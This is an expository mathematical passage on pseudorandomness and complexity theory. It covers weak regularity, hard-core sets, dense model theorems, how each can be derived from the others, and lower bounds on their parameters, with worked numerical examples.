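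Cryptographers use a version of the theorem for targets that output several bits. Suppose a device leaks $\ell$ bits about its secret key, perhaps through its power consumption, and these bits are a complicated function of the key. The *leakage simulation lemma* of Jetchev and Pietrzak provides a much simpler randomized function whose output bounded testers cannot distinguish from the real leak, even when given the key. According to Hu and Vadhan, the simulator's complexity is polynomial in $2^\ell$, so the lemma is useful only for short leaks.

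### Graphs and cuts

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. To apply the regularity theorem, let the domain be the set of all pairs of vertices, and let $g$ be 1 on the pairs with an edge and 0 on the others. The testers are *cuts*. For disjoint sets of vertices $S$ and $T$, the tester $f_{S,T}$ is 1 on the pairs with one vertex in $S$ and the other in $T$, and 0 on the others. A simulator $h$ assigns each pair a weight between 0 and 1, so it is a weighted graph. Indistinguishability means that across every cut, the total weight in $h$ differs from the number of edges in the graph by at most $\varepsilon$ times the total number of pairs in the domain.

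This is the *weak regularity lemma* of Frieze and Kannan. The loop needs at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ cuts, however many vertices the graph has. A random graph needs no cuts. If a fair coin toss decides whether each pair among 1,000 vertices is joined, the graph has about 250,000 edges, and almost certainly the number of edges in every cut is within 12,000 of half the cut's pairs. The graph with weight ½ on every pair is therefore a good approximation, although it is off by ½ on each pair.

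A cut helps in the case of a hexagon. Number its corners 1 to 6 in order. Six of the 15 pairs are edges, and every edge joins an odd corner to an even one. The cut between odd and even corners contains nine pairs, so we spread the six edges over them with a weight of ⅔ each. This lowers the mean squared error from 6/15 to 2/15. The total weight across any cut now differs from the number of edges by at most 4/3, which is about 9% of the 15 pairs. One of the worst cuts separates {1, 2} from {4, 5}, where there are no edges but the pairs 1–4 and 2–5 each have weight ⅔. So a single cut gives a simulator with $\varepsilon$ = 0.09, even though it gives opposite corners the same weight as neighbours.

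The step in the hexagon subtracts the average error over the cut instead of a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Frieze and Kannan's theorem concerns matrices, and Krčál, in *Quick approximation to matrices*, summarizes it for any real matrix $A$. The approximation is a sum of *cut matrices*, each of which has one constant value on a block of rows $S$ and columns $T$ and is zero elsewhere. The errors in any block add up to at most

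$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{|S|\,|T|}\;\|A\|_F ,$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The energy argument explains the form of this bound. If the errors in a block add up to $w$, subtracting their average from the block lowers the sum of squared errors by $w^2/(|S||T|)$. Whenever a block violates the bound, this drop is more than $\varepsilon^2\|A\|_F^2$, so it can happen at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The bound is also stricter for small blocks than one that allows the same error on every cut.

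Grouping the vertices that lie on the same side of every cut gives a partition, and the weight $h$ is constant between any two groups. But each vertex is in $S$, in $T$ or in neither, so $k$ cuts can produce up to $3^k$ groups. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 cuts, that is about $5\times10^{47}$, far more than the number of vertices in any real graph. The list of cuts is much shorter. It takes about 160 bits per vertex, which is less than a full list of edges and non-edges takes for graphs with more than about 320 vertices. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) relates these partitions to fair predictors, with weak regularity corresponding to multiaccuracy.

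Frieze and Kannan used the approximation to design algorithms for problems such as maximum cut, the problem of dividing the vertices into two sides with as many edges as possible between them. In the weighted graph, the value of a division depends only on how many vertices of each group go to each side. The best division of the weighted graph is also nearly the best for the original, because no cut's value differs much between the two graphs. The deterministic algorithm in *A Fast New Algorithm for Weak Graph Regularity* (2018) finds the approximation without searching through all cuts. It takes $\varepsilon^{-O(1)}n^2$ time on a graph with $n$ vertices, while reading the graph takes about $n^2$.

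The lemma is informative only for dense graphs. A ring of 1,000 vertices has 1,000 edges among nearly 500,000 pairs, so for $\varepsilon=0.01$ the graph with no edges is an acceptable approximation. The dense model theorem addresses the same difficulty for sparse sets of integers.

Szemerédi's regularity lemma, from the 1970s, gives a much stronger guarantee than weak regularity. For all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of the pairs of groups, the density of edges between any large subset of one group and any large subset of the other is within $\gamma$ of the density between the whole groups. The number of groups can be as large as a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is polynomial in $1/\gamma$, whereas weak regularity needs at most an exponential number.

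## Deriving the theorems from one another

The hard-core lemma assumes a hard target and the dense model theorem assumes a pseudorandom distribution, while the regularity theorem holds for any target. Trevisan and colleagues derived the first two from the regularity theorem, each with about a page of algebra. Impagliazzo found a separate derivation of the dense model theorem from the hard-core lemma. Since all three theorems are true, saying that one implies another means little by itself. Gakkhar (2012), in *Hardcore Measures, Dense Models and Low Complexity Approximations*, points out that such a derivation matters only if it loses little in the parameters and turns a construction for one theorem into a construction for the other.

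### From a simulator to a hard core

Let $g$ be a yes/no target that is δ-hard for all functions of sufficiently large complexity relative to $F$, and let $h$ be a simulator with error $\gamma$ and the same average as $g$. Trevisan and colleagues give each input $x$ the weight $|g(x)-h(x)|$, the amount by which the simulator's value differs from the target's. Dividing by the total weight gives a distribution $A$.

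Hardness makes $A$ dense. To turn $h$ into a yes/no function, pick a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and let $h_t(x)=1$ when $h(x)\ge t$. If $g(x)=1$, this answer is wrong with probability $1-h(x)$, and if $g(x)=0$, it is wrong with probability $h(x)$. In both cases the probability is $|g(x)-h(x)|$, so

$$\Pr_{x,t}[h_t(x)\neq g(x)]=\mathbb{E}_x\,|g(x)-h(x)| .$$

Each $h_t$ takes only one more operation than $h$, so it errs on at least a $\delta$ fraction of inputs. The average weight is therefore at least $\delta$. Since no weight exceeds 1, $A$ gives no input more than $1/(\delta N)$. (The printed proof has "$h_t(x)=g(x)$" where it needs "≠", and the inequality in its next line then has to be reversed. The conclusion is correct.)

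Indistinguishability makes $A$ hard. For any yes/no tester $f$,

$$|g-h|\cdot \mathbf{1}[f=g]\;=\;\bigl(f-\tfrac12\bigr)(g-h)+\tfrac12\,|g-h| ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[f=g]$ is 1 if $f$ is right on the input and 0 otherwise. The two terms on the right add up to $|g-h|$ when $f$ is right and cancel when it is wrong. Now average over the inputs. The $-\tfrac12$ contributes nothing because $g$ and $h$ have the same average, and $\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]$ is at most $\gamma$. Dividing by the average weight gives

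$$\Pr_{x\sim A}[f(x)=g(x)]\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{\mathbb{E}|g-h|}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{\delta} .$$

With $\gamma=\varepsilon\delta$ this is the hard-core lemma.

In the four-input example, the limiting simulator is 1, 0, ½, ½ and $g$ is 1, 0, 1, 0. The weights are 0, 0, ½, ½, so $A$ is the uniform distribution on {c, d}. Stopping the loop after two steps gives a cruder simulator and a cruder hard core. At that point $h$ is ¾, ¼, ½, ½, and $A$ gives a and b probability 1/6 each and c and d probability ⅓ each. Since $\gamma$ is 1/16 and the average weight is 3/8, the bound is ½ + 1/6 = ⅔. Both testers succeed with probability exactly ⅔, and no distribution of density ¾ can do better against them.

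The guaranteed density is $\delta$, half the optimum, and the actual density can be nearly that low. Suppose the testers can only distinguish the left half of a large domain from the right half. On the left, $g$ is an independent fair coin toss for each input. On the right, it is 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The best guess errs on 25.5% of the domain, so a hard core of density 51% should exist. The simulator is ½ on the left and 0.01 on the right, and the weights average 0.26. But the few inputs on the right where $g$ is 1 have weight 0.99, almost twice the weight of the inputs on the left, so the density of $A$ is only about 26%.

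A simulator also proves Yao's XOR lemma without a hard core, as Trevisan and colleagues show in the earlier version of their paper. Write answers as ±1, so that the parity of $k$ answers becomes a product, and let $g_-=(g-h)/2$ and $g_+=(g+h)/2$. Splitting one factor at a time gives

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} g(x_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl[\prod_{j<i}g_+(x_j)\Bigr]\,g_-(x_i)\,\Bigl[\prod_{j>i}g(x_j)\Bigr]+\prod_{j=1}^{k}g_+(x_j) .$$

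By hardness, the average of $|g_+|$ is at most $1-\delta$, so the last product contributes at most $(1-\delta)^k$ to any correlation. In the $i$-th term of the sum, fixing every input except $x_i$ turns the tester into a function in $F$. If the simulator has error $\varepsilon\delta$, this function's correlation with $g_-$ is at most $\varepsilon\delta$, so the term contributes at most $\varepsilon\delta(1-\delta)^{i-1}$. The $k$ terms together contribute at most $\varepsilon$, so every tester's correlation with the parity is at most $(1-\delta)^k+\varepsilon$.

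### From a simulator to a dense model

For the dense model theorem, the target is the density of $D$ relative to $R$. Let

$$g(x)=\frac{\delta\,D(x)}{R(x)}$$

where $R(x)$ is positive, and 0 elsewhere. Because $D$ is δ-dense in $R$, this lies between 0 and 1. Its average under $R$ is $\delta$. Now apply the regularity theorem with inputs drawn from $R$ instead of uniformly. The simulator $h$ is a formula built from testers, so it has a value on every input in the domain, including those that $R$ never produces. Let $M$ be the distribution on the whole domain with probabilities proportional to $h$.

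Suppose $h$ has error $\varepsilon/2$, and $R$ is ε-pseudorandom for testers with values between −1 and 1 that are slightly more complex than $h$. Then for every $f$ in $F$,

$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]=\mathbb{E}_R[gf]\;\overset{\varepsilon/2}{\approx}\;\mathbb{E}_R[hf]\;\overset{\varepsilon}{\approx}\;\mathbb{E}_U[hf]\;\overset{\varepsilon}{\approx}\;\delta\,\mathbb{E}_M[f] ,$$

where the label on each sign bounds the difference. The first approximation holds because $h$ simulates $g$ on $R$. The second uses the pseudorandomness of $R$ against the product $hf$. The third holds because $\mathbb{E}_U[hf]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_U[h]\cdot\mathbb{E}_M[f]$, and $\mathbb{E}_U[h]$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\delta$. The differences add up to $5\varepsilon/2$, and dividing by $\delta$ gives

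$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\mathbb{E}_M[f]\,\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{5\varepsilon}{2\delta} .$$

The model has density at least $\delta-\varepsilon$.

The second approximation fails in the earlier example, where $R$ is uniform on {a, d}, $D$ always produces a, $f_1$ accepts a and b, and $f_2$ accepts a and c. On $R$, the target is 1 at a and 0 at d, and $f_1$ takes the same values, so $h=f_1$ is a perfect simulator there. But on the whole domain $f_1$ also accepts b, so $M$ is uniform on {a, b}, and $f_2$ averages ½ on $M$ and 1 on $D$. The product $f_1f_2$ is the vote that exposed $R$ before.

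This proof gives a formula for $M$, which the duality proof does not. Evaluating $h$ at an input gives that input's probability under $M$ up to a common factor, and the keep-or-retry sampler from the previous section draws from $M$ in about $1/\delta$ attempts.

The formula can be long. For the generator whose seed lost ten bits, with $\delta=1/1024$ and a permitted error of 0.01 in the model, the calculation requires $\varepsilon\approx3.9\times10^{-6}$, so $R$ must be about as close to uniform as in the duality proof, which required $2.4\times10^{-6}$. But the loop may need $1/\varepsilon^2$, or about 65 billion, testers, whereas the duality proof used a vote of 1.1 million.

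Reingold and colleagues used dense models to derive a regularity lemma for sparse graphs. A graph is pseudorandom here if every cut contains nearly the same share of the graph's edges as of all vertex pairs. Any subgraph with a $\delta$ share of those edges is then modeled by a dense graph in which every cut contains nearly the same share of edges as in the subgraph. Szemerédi's lemma applies to the model, and the resulting partition also works for the sparse subgraph. This gave a new proof of a kind of lemma that Kohayakawa and Rödl had already proved.

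### From a hard core to a dense model

Impagliazzo noticed that if a set looks larger than it is, membership in it must be hard to guess, and so has a hard core. He did not publish the argument, but Gakkhar's thesis contains a full proof. Holden Lee's *Learning Models of Mathematical Objects* (2017) gives a shorter one in notes from a Simons Institute working group.

Let $D$ be pseudodense, so that $\mathbb{E}_U[f]\ge\delta\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\varepsilon$ for all small votes $f$ of testers. Now play a guessing game. With probability $\delta'=\delta/(1+\delta)$, draw $x$ from $D$ and label it 1. Otherwise draw $x$ from the uniform distribution and label it 0. The guesser sees $x$ but not the label. A vote $f$ is right with probability

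$$\delta'\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]+(1-\delta')\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}_U[f]\bigr)=1-\delta'+\frac{\delta\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\mathbb{E}_U[f]}{1+\delta}\;\le\;1-\delta'+\varepsilon .$$

Always guessing 0 already succeeds with probability $1-\delta'$, so the votes gain almost nothing, and the label is $(\delta'-\varepsilon)$-hard.

The strong form of the hard-core lemma gives a hard core of density about $2\delta'$ in the mixture. Neither constant guess is right much more than half the time on the hard core, so each label makes up about half of it, which is a $\delta'$ share of the mixture. Only a $\delta'$ share of the mixture has label 1, so the hard core contains almost all of $D$. The half with label 0 is the model $M$. It is a $\delta'$ share of the mixture taken from the uniform part, which has weight $1-\delta'$, so it has density $\delta'/(1-\delta')=\delta$ in the uniform distribution. No tester can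 guess the labels on the hard core, so none can tell $M$ from $D$.

For $\delta=\tfrac12$, one third of the mixture comes from $D$ and two thirds from the uniform distribution. The hard core contains nearly all of the part from $D$ and half of the uniform part, so $M$ is $\tfrac12$-dense.

This argument depends on the factor of two in density. A hard core of density only $\delta'$ could contain as little as half of $D$, and the rest of the hard core would then model only that part of $D$. The remaining part of $D$ might look quite different. Even with the strong lemma, the hard core may miss a share of order $\varepsilon$ of the mixture, which is a fraction of order $\varepsilon/\delta$ of $D$. Gakkhar obtains a model of density $\delta-3\varepsilon$ with error $12\varepsilon/\delta$. For $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error is 0.12.

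If the hard core has a formula, so does the model. The abstract of Impagliazzo's talk *Algorithmic Dense Model Theorems, Decompositions, and Regularity Theorems* reports that Holenstein's proof of the strong lemma yields models definable from the original testers. Such constructive models lead back to simulators. Given a target $g$ with average $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$, let $D$ have probabilities proportional to $g$. This $D$ is already α-dense, so it is trivially its own dense model. The useful part is that the theorem supplies a simple one, with probabilities proportional to some function $h$. After rescaling $h$ to average about $\alpha$, we have

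$$\mathbb{E}[fg]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]\;\approx\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_M[f]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[fh] ,$$

so $h$ is a simulator for $g$. If $\alpha$ is below ½, the same argument works for $1-g$.

Repeating the dense model step can improve on the direct method. Impagliazzo considers graphs with $\Delta n^2$ edges on $n$ vertices in *Recursively Applying Constructive Dense Model Theorems and Weak Regularity*. Applying Frieze and Kannan's theorem directly gives an approximation whose rank has an exponent proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. In the recursive version, the exponent depends on $\Delta$ only through $\log(1/\Delta)$, which matters for sparse graphs.

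### A hard core by repeated partition

Reingold and colleagues also applied a method from additive combinatorics to complexity theory. They proved a hard-core theorem by dividing the domain into blocks, as Green, Tao and Ziegler had done for dense models.

The construction starts with the whole domain as one block. In each block, the predictor gives whichever answer $g$ gives more often there, and the inputs where this is wrong are called *minority inputs*. After $k$ splits, the predictor uses only $k$ testers and a table with one answer per block. If $g$ is $\delta$-hard for all functions of $k$ testers, minority inputs therefore make up at least a $\delta$ fraction of the domain. When the blocks are grouped by predicted answer, at least one group, $H$, contains minority inputs amounting to at least $\delta/2$ of the domain. If some tester beats the better constant answer on $H$ by more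 than $\varepsilon$, the construction splits every block according to that tester's answers and repeats. Otherwise, it stops.

We can bound the number of splits using a potential function, the average of $p(x)^2$, where $p(x)$ is the fraction of inputs in the block of $x$ on which $g$ is 1. The potential lies between 0 and 1, and no split lowers it. If the tester beats the constant answer by $\alpha$ within a block, the split raises that block's average by at least $\alpha^2$. The group $H$ covers at least a $\delta$ fraction of the domain, because each of its blocks contains at least as many majority inputs as minority ones. An advantage of $\varepsilon$ on $H$ therefore raises the potential by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$, and the process stops within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ splits. This is another form of the energy argument from the regularity theorem, because the mean squared error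 of the block averages equals $\mathbb{E}[g]$ minus the potential.

In the four-input example, each constant is right on two inputs and $f_1$ is right on three, so the first split uses $f_1$. This split gives the blocks {a} and {b, c, d} and raises the potential from ¼ to ⅓. On {b, c, d}, always answering 0 is right on two of three inputs, and so are $f_1$ and $f_2$. The process stops with $H$ = {b, c, d}, which is the set of inputs that $f_1$ rejects.

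The set $H$ is thus *efficiently recognisable*: a circuit can decide whether an input belongs to it by running the $k$ testers and looking up the block. The hard cores from Nisan's proof come with no such circuit. Trevisan's 2007 blog post *Impagliazzo Hard-Core Sets via "Finitary Ergodic-Theory"* puts the required hardness at circuits of size

$$\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon,1/\delta)\cdot s+\exp\bigl(\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon,1/\delta)\bigr) .$$

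The exponential term comes from the table, as in the partition proof of dense models. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound on $k$ is 20,000, and the table could have $2^{20{,}000}$ entries. No function on fewer than about 20,000 input bits is hard for circuits of that size.

### Recognisable or balanced

The conclusion is also weaker than in the hard-core lemma, because $g$ need not be balanced on $H$. The theorem guarantees only that, within $H$, $g$ takes each value on at least a $\delta/2$ fraction of the whole domain, and that testers predict $g$ hardly better than always guessing its more common value on $H$. A tester's answer may still give useful information about $g$. In {b, c, d}, tester $f_2$ answers 1 on c, the only input where $g$ is 1, and on one of the two inputs where $g$ is 0. Seeing that answer raises the chance that $g=1$ from ⅓ to ½, which doesn't make 1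 a better guess than 0.

Reingold and colleagues removed this remaining information by collecting blocks with nearly the same fraction of 1s. The resulting set is still recognisable, and on it every tester's averages on the 1s and the 0s of $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. However, the set's guaranteed density is only of order $\varepsilon\delta^2$, and the number of testers rises to order $1/(\delta^2\varepsilon^4)$.

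They also used a partition to obtain a balanced hard core of the optimal density $2\delta$. To sample from it, one picks a block with probability proportional to its number of minority inputs, then tosses a coin to choose between a random minority input and a random majority input from that block. In Lee's notes, this is a weighting in which minority inputs have weight 1 and majority inputs have weight $(1-p)/p$ in a block where a fraction $p$ of inputs are in the majority. In the example with the left and right halves, all the coin-toss inputs on the left now have weight 1, the same as the rare 1s on the right, and the density rises from 26% to the full 51%. But computing an input's weight requires knowing whether it is in the minority, and therefore knowing $g$.

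No proof can avoid this conflict in general. Reingold and colleagues consider a random $g$ that is 1 on each input independently with probability $1-\delta$. With high probability, small circuits can do little better than always answering 1, so $g$ is about δ-hard. But $g$ is also 1 on about a $1-\delta$ fraction of any set that a small circuit recognises, unless the set is very small, because the circuit does not depend on the random choices. There are few enough small circuits for this to hold for all of them at once. For 40-bit inputs and $\delta=0.02$, almost every such $g$ is 1 on between 97% and 99% of every set that contains at least 2% of the domain and that a circuit with 100,000 gates can recognise.

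A balanced hard core does exist for this $g$. It consists of all the 0s and an equal number of randomly chosen 1s, and has density about $2\delta$. A circuit would have to find the 0s to recognise it, which is the hard problem. Requiring $g$ to be balanced on the whole domain does not help either. Let $g(x)$ equal the first bit of $x$ with probability $1-\delta$ and the opposite bit otherwise. This function is balanced overall, but on every recognisable set of noticeable density, the first bit still equals $g(x)$ on nearly a $1-\delta$ fraction of inputs.

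The simulator's hard core has the same limitation. A small circuit can compute the weight $|g(x)-h(x)|$ from $x$ and the correct answer $g(x)$, but generally not from $x$ alone.

### The cost of each route

The routes to a hard core differ widely in cost. The table leaves out constant factors, and its last column takes $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

| Route | Density | Testers combined | In numbers |
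|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan's game | $\delta$ | $\log(1/\delta\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,800 |
| Simulator with weights $\lvert g-h\rvert$ | $\delta$ | $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ | 1 million |
| Repeated partition, balanced version | $2\delta$ | $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, plus a table exponential in this number | 1 million, plus the table |
| Calibrated simulator | $2\delta$ | $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ | 1 million |
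| Multicalibrated simulator | $2\delta$ | $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$ | $6\times10^{25}$ |

The last two rows come from *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025). A simulator $h$ is calibrated if $g$ is 1 on about a fraction $v$ of the inputs where $h$ predicts $v$. With calibration and a reweighted form of the usual tests, they reach density $2\delta$ using the same order of number of testers as the plain simulator. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) had already reached density $2\delta$ using multicalibration. For that result, the table gives the 2025 paper's complexity figure because the smaller one stated in 2023 appears to be wrong.

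The derivations show that one principle underlies all three theorems: either a small combination of testers exposes the object, or some simple or dense substitute passes every test. Lee traces this principle from boosting to hard cores, dense models and weak regularity, and finds that the number of testers stays the same at each step. The accuracy changes, because an advantage of $\varepsilon$ on the hard core becomes an error of order $\varepsilon/\delta$ in the dense model.

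Deriving the theorems from one another can also worsen their parameters. Gakkhar's chain of reductions starts from the strong hard-core lemma and returns to it with worse bounds, because one link uses the weights $|g-h|$. Gakkhar avoids this loss by proving all three theorems directly from a stronger, algorithmic version of the game between testers and models. That gives order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ testers for hard cores and dense models, and order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for simulators. The loss therefore came from the reduction, and an optimal bound for one theorem need not give an optimal bound for another theorem derived from it.

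## Lower bounds: what no proof can avoid

Each theorem so far loses something between its hypothesis and its conclusion. The circuits get smaller, the simulator is larger than the testers it fools, and the testers must be able to take votes. Some of these losses may come only from the method of proof, and a better proof could remove them. Others may be unavoidable because the stronger conclusion is false for some function.

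### Proofs that combine testers

Known proofs of the hard-core lemma combine $q$ testers into one circuit, so they lose a factor of $q$ in circuit size. Lu, Tsai and Wu, in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, call a proof *strongly black-box* if it works for every target and every class of testers, and its combined circuit runs $q$ testers on its own input and applies a fixed rule to their answers. They show that any such proof needs $q$ to be at least on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

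To see why, suppose $g$ is random and the testers are noisy copies of it, each right on each input with probability slightly above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, independently of the others. With enough copies, some copy beats guessing by $\varepsilon$ on every dense set, so $g$ has no hard core. But the combined circuit's only information about $g(x)$ is $q$ noisy votes. If each vote is right with probability 0.55, it takes about 420 votes for their majority to be right 98% of the time.

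This result limits only the method of polling testers, and a circuit for a particular $g$ might instead exploit some structure in $g$. Lu, Tsai and Wu thought that ruling this out would require proving lower bounds on circuit size, which seemed "far beyond our reach".

### The majority of 10,000 bits

Blanc and colleagues ruled it out in 2024. They begin with a simpler measure of complexity, the number of input bits a tester reads. Let $g$ be the majority of $k=10{,}000$ bits.

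A tester that reads 5,000 bits does best to answer with their majority. This answer is wrong when the unread bits have the opposite majority and a larger margin. The two halves have the same distribution, so each condition holds about half the time, and the tester errs on about a quarter of the domain. For large $k$, no tester that reads half the bits agrees with the majority of all the bits on 80% or more of inputs.

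Now consider testers that read a single bit. Write bits as ±1. On every input, multiplying each bit by the majority and adding up the results gives the margin $|x_1+\dots+x_k|$. On any distribution $A$, the average correlation between a bit and the majority is therefore

$$\frac1k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\bigl|x_1+\dots+x_k\bigr| .$$

The margin averages about 80 on the whole domain, so each bit has correlation 0.008 and is right 50.4% of the time. The hardest set of density ½ contains the inputs with the closest votes, where the margin averages about 32, so some bit is right at least 50.16% of the time. In general, no single margin has probability above order $1/\sqrt k$. The margin therefore averages at least order $c\sqrt k$ on a set of density $c$, and some bit has an advantage of order $c/\sqrt k$.

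The majority is thus hard for testers that read 5,000 bits, but once $\varepsilon$ is below a constant times $1/\sqrt k$, it has no hard core of constant density even for testers that read one bit. The number of bits read falls by a factor of order $k$, which is order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### From bits to circuits

A small circuit can count 10,000 bits, so the majority itself is easy for circuits. Blanc and colleagues make it hard by replacing each bit with a yes/no function $u_i$ of its own block of $m$ bits:

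$$g(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\mathrm{Maj}\bigl(u_1(x_1),\dots,u_k(x_k)\bigr) .$$

Each $u_i$ equals 1 on exactly half of its inputs, so a dense distribution on the blocks produces an equally dense distribution on the $k$ values. One of the $u_i$ therefore still has an advantage of order $1/\sqrt k$. A circuit with order $2^m/m$ gates can compute any $u_i$ exactly, so for every dense distribution, some small circuit beats guessing.

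It remains to show that being right on 99% of inputs takes about $k$ times as many gates. This is difficult because a circuit could approximate every $u_i$ a little instead of computing any of them exactly. Blanc and colleagues count an approximation that has correlation $\alpha_i$ with $u_i$ as $\alpha_i^2$ of an exact computation. They then show that using such approximations saves at most a constant factor. Given any set of approximations, they instead compute each $u_i$ exactly with probability $\alpha_i^2$ and ignore it otherwise. The expected total stays the same, and the expected error at most doubles. This reduces the problem to testers that read some of the $k$ values and ignore the rest, which the majority example already covers.

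A counting argument completes the proof. For any fixed circuit, only a $2^{-\Omega(k2^m)}$ fraction of the choices of the $u_i$ give a $g$ that agrees with the circuit on 99% of inputs. There are at most about $s^{O(s)}$ circuits of size $s$. When $s$ is a small constant times $k\,2^m/m$, this is too few to cover all the choices, so some $g$ is hard for all of them.

The argument avoids the obstacle that Lu, Tsai and Wu saw because it doesn't identify a hard $g$. An explicit example would still require a circuit lower bound for a specific function. The $u_i$ also have to differ. If they are all the same function, then by a theorem of Uhlig a circuit of order $2^m/m$ gates can compute all $k$ values, and computing a single value can already require that order of gates.

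The same functions also give a lower bound for boosting. Suppose a weak learner needs $m$ examples to beat guessing by $\varepsilon$ on every dense distribution. Learning the target to 99% accuracy can then take $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the weak learner succeeds with $m$ examples on every distribution, dense or not, $O(m/\varepsilon)$ examples are enough.

### A shorter proof and an open factor

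The 2024 theorem covers a limited range of circuit sizes, and this range is empty for $n$-bit inputs with $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$. Kumar covers almost all sizes up to $2^n/n$ with a simpler function, a random function of the first $k$ input bits, but the proof requires $s \ge 1/\varepsilon^{2+c}$ for some constant $c>0$.

A random function of $k$ bits is hard, by a counting argument, for circuits somewhat smaller than its table of $2^k$ answers. But a much smaller circuit can beat guessing by dividing the table into blocks of 64 entries and storing only the more common answer in each block. In 64 fair coin tosses, the more common side comes up about 55% of the time on average, so a table 64 times smaller gives an advantage of 5 percentage points. In general, blocks of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ entries give advantage $\varepsilon$.

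For this to work on every distribution, the blocks must stay unbalanced after reweighting. Kumar ensures this by first flipping some of the answers according to an easily computed pseudorandom pattern in which any four entries are independent. This unbalances a constant fraction of the blocks, and the circuit can undo the flips at the end. Every distribution therefore has such a small circuit, including distributions concentrated on very few inputs.

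Strongly black-box proofs of the hard-core lemma must lose a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$. Whether the lemma itself must lose it is still open, and Kumar lists this as a conjecture. There is also no similar result for Yao's XOR lemma. Impagliazzo asked in 1995 why proofs of that kind always trade circuit size for unpredictability, and Blanc and colleagues call proving that the trade is necessary a well-known challenge.

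### The ceiling on density

Impagliazzo's coin-toss example showed that some $\delta$-hard functions have no hard core of density above $2\delta$, so no proof can guarantee one. Allowing testers an advantage of $\varepsilon$ on the hard core raises the limit only to $2\delta/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 4.4% for $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Holenstein's theorem achieves $2\delta$, so no substantial improvement is possible. Gopalan and colleagues derive the same relation between density and hardness by adding noise to a function, which is harder the less noise it takes to make it look random to the testers. If coin tosses replace the answers outside a hard core of density $2\delta$, the whole function looks random to them. The tosses change half the answers on a $1-2\delta$ share of the domain, or $\tfrac12-\delta$ of all answers. A tester is wrong on about half of the noisy answers,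 so it must be wrong on at least about $\tfrac12-(\tfrac12-\delta)=\delta$ of the true ones.

### Simulators cannot be much smaller than their testers

The regularity theorem gives a simulator about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the testers it fools. In cryptography one would like the reverse, a small simulator that fools much larger testers. Trevisan and colleagues show that this is impossible in general. For every size $s\ge n$ there is a target $g$ with values ±1 such that, for every $h$ of size $s$, some tester $f$ of size $s\cdot\mathrm{poly}(n)$ has

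$$\mathbb{E}[fg]-\mathbb{E}[fh]\;\ge\;0.9 .$$

The target $g$ has to look random to circuits of size $s$ and still be computable by somewhat larger ones. A completely random $g$ would not work, because a constant function simulates it well.

Trevisan and colleagues choose $g$ from a family of *$t$-wise independent* hash functions, whose values on any $t$ inputs are independent fair coin tosses. For example, $g$ can be one output bit of a polynomial with $t$ random coefficients over a field of $2^n$ elements. For a fixed $h$, the probability that the correlation $\mathbb{E}[gh]$ exceeds 0.1 shrinks exponentially in $t$. If $t is slightly larger than $s$, this probability stays below 1 even when summed over all circuits of size $s$, so some $g$ in the family has correlation at most 0.1 with every $h$ of size $s$. Evaluating the polynomial takes only about $t$ multiplications, so $g$ can serve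 as the tester. With $f=g$, the first average is 1 and the second is at most 0.1.

For 100-bit inputs and yes/no simulators with a million gates, about 1.3 million coefficients are enough. The tester does about one field multiplication per coefficient, and each multiplication takes about 20,000 gates with the schoolbook method. The tester therefore has about 26 billion gates, 26,000 times as many as each simulator it exposes.

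This limit applies when the simulator's size is fixed before the target is chosen. Supersimulators avoid it by letting the size depend on the target.

### Testers that cannot count votes

The three testers that were never wrong together had no good hard core because their majority vote was always right and the class did not contain it. The same failure occurs for classes that complexity theorists study. In a *constant-depth circuit*, gates may take any number of inputs, but no chain of gates is longer than a fixed bound. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind cannot compute the majority of many bits, even approximately, and adding gates that test whether the sum of their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime does not change this.

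Lu, Tsai and Wu use this to show that no black-box proof of the hard-core lemma works for these circuits when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/n$, because such a proof would turn single-bit testers into a constant-depth circuit that approximates majority. The result covers even *weakly black-box* proofs, which may use the testers in any way and receive arbitrary advice.

Their example, the majority of an odd number $k$ of bits, also refutes the lemma directly for this class. For large $k$, every circuit in the class errs on a constant fraction of inputs. But the bits that agree with the majority always outnumber the others by at least 1, so on any distribution some bit has correlation at least $1/k$ with the majority. Single bits belong to the class, so there is no hard core with $\varepsilon$ below $1/(2k)$.

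Impagliazzo and McGuire prove similar failures for the dense model theorem in *Comparing computational entropies below majority*. For any class of testers, a distribution with a dense model is a dense part of some pseudorandom distribution, and every dense part of a pseudorandom distribution is pseudodense. Only the reverse implications need a threshold vote.

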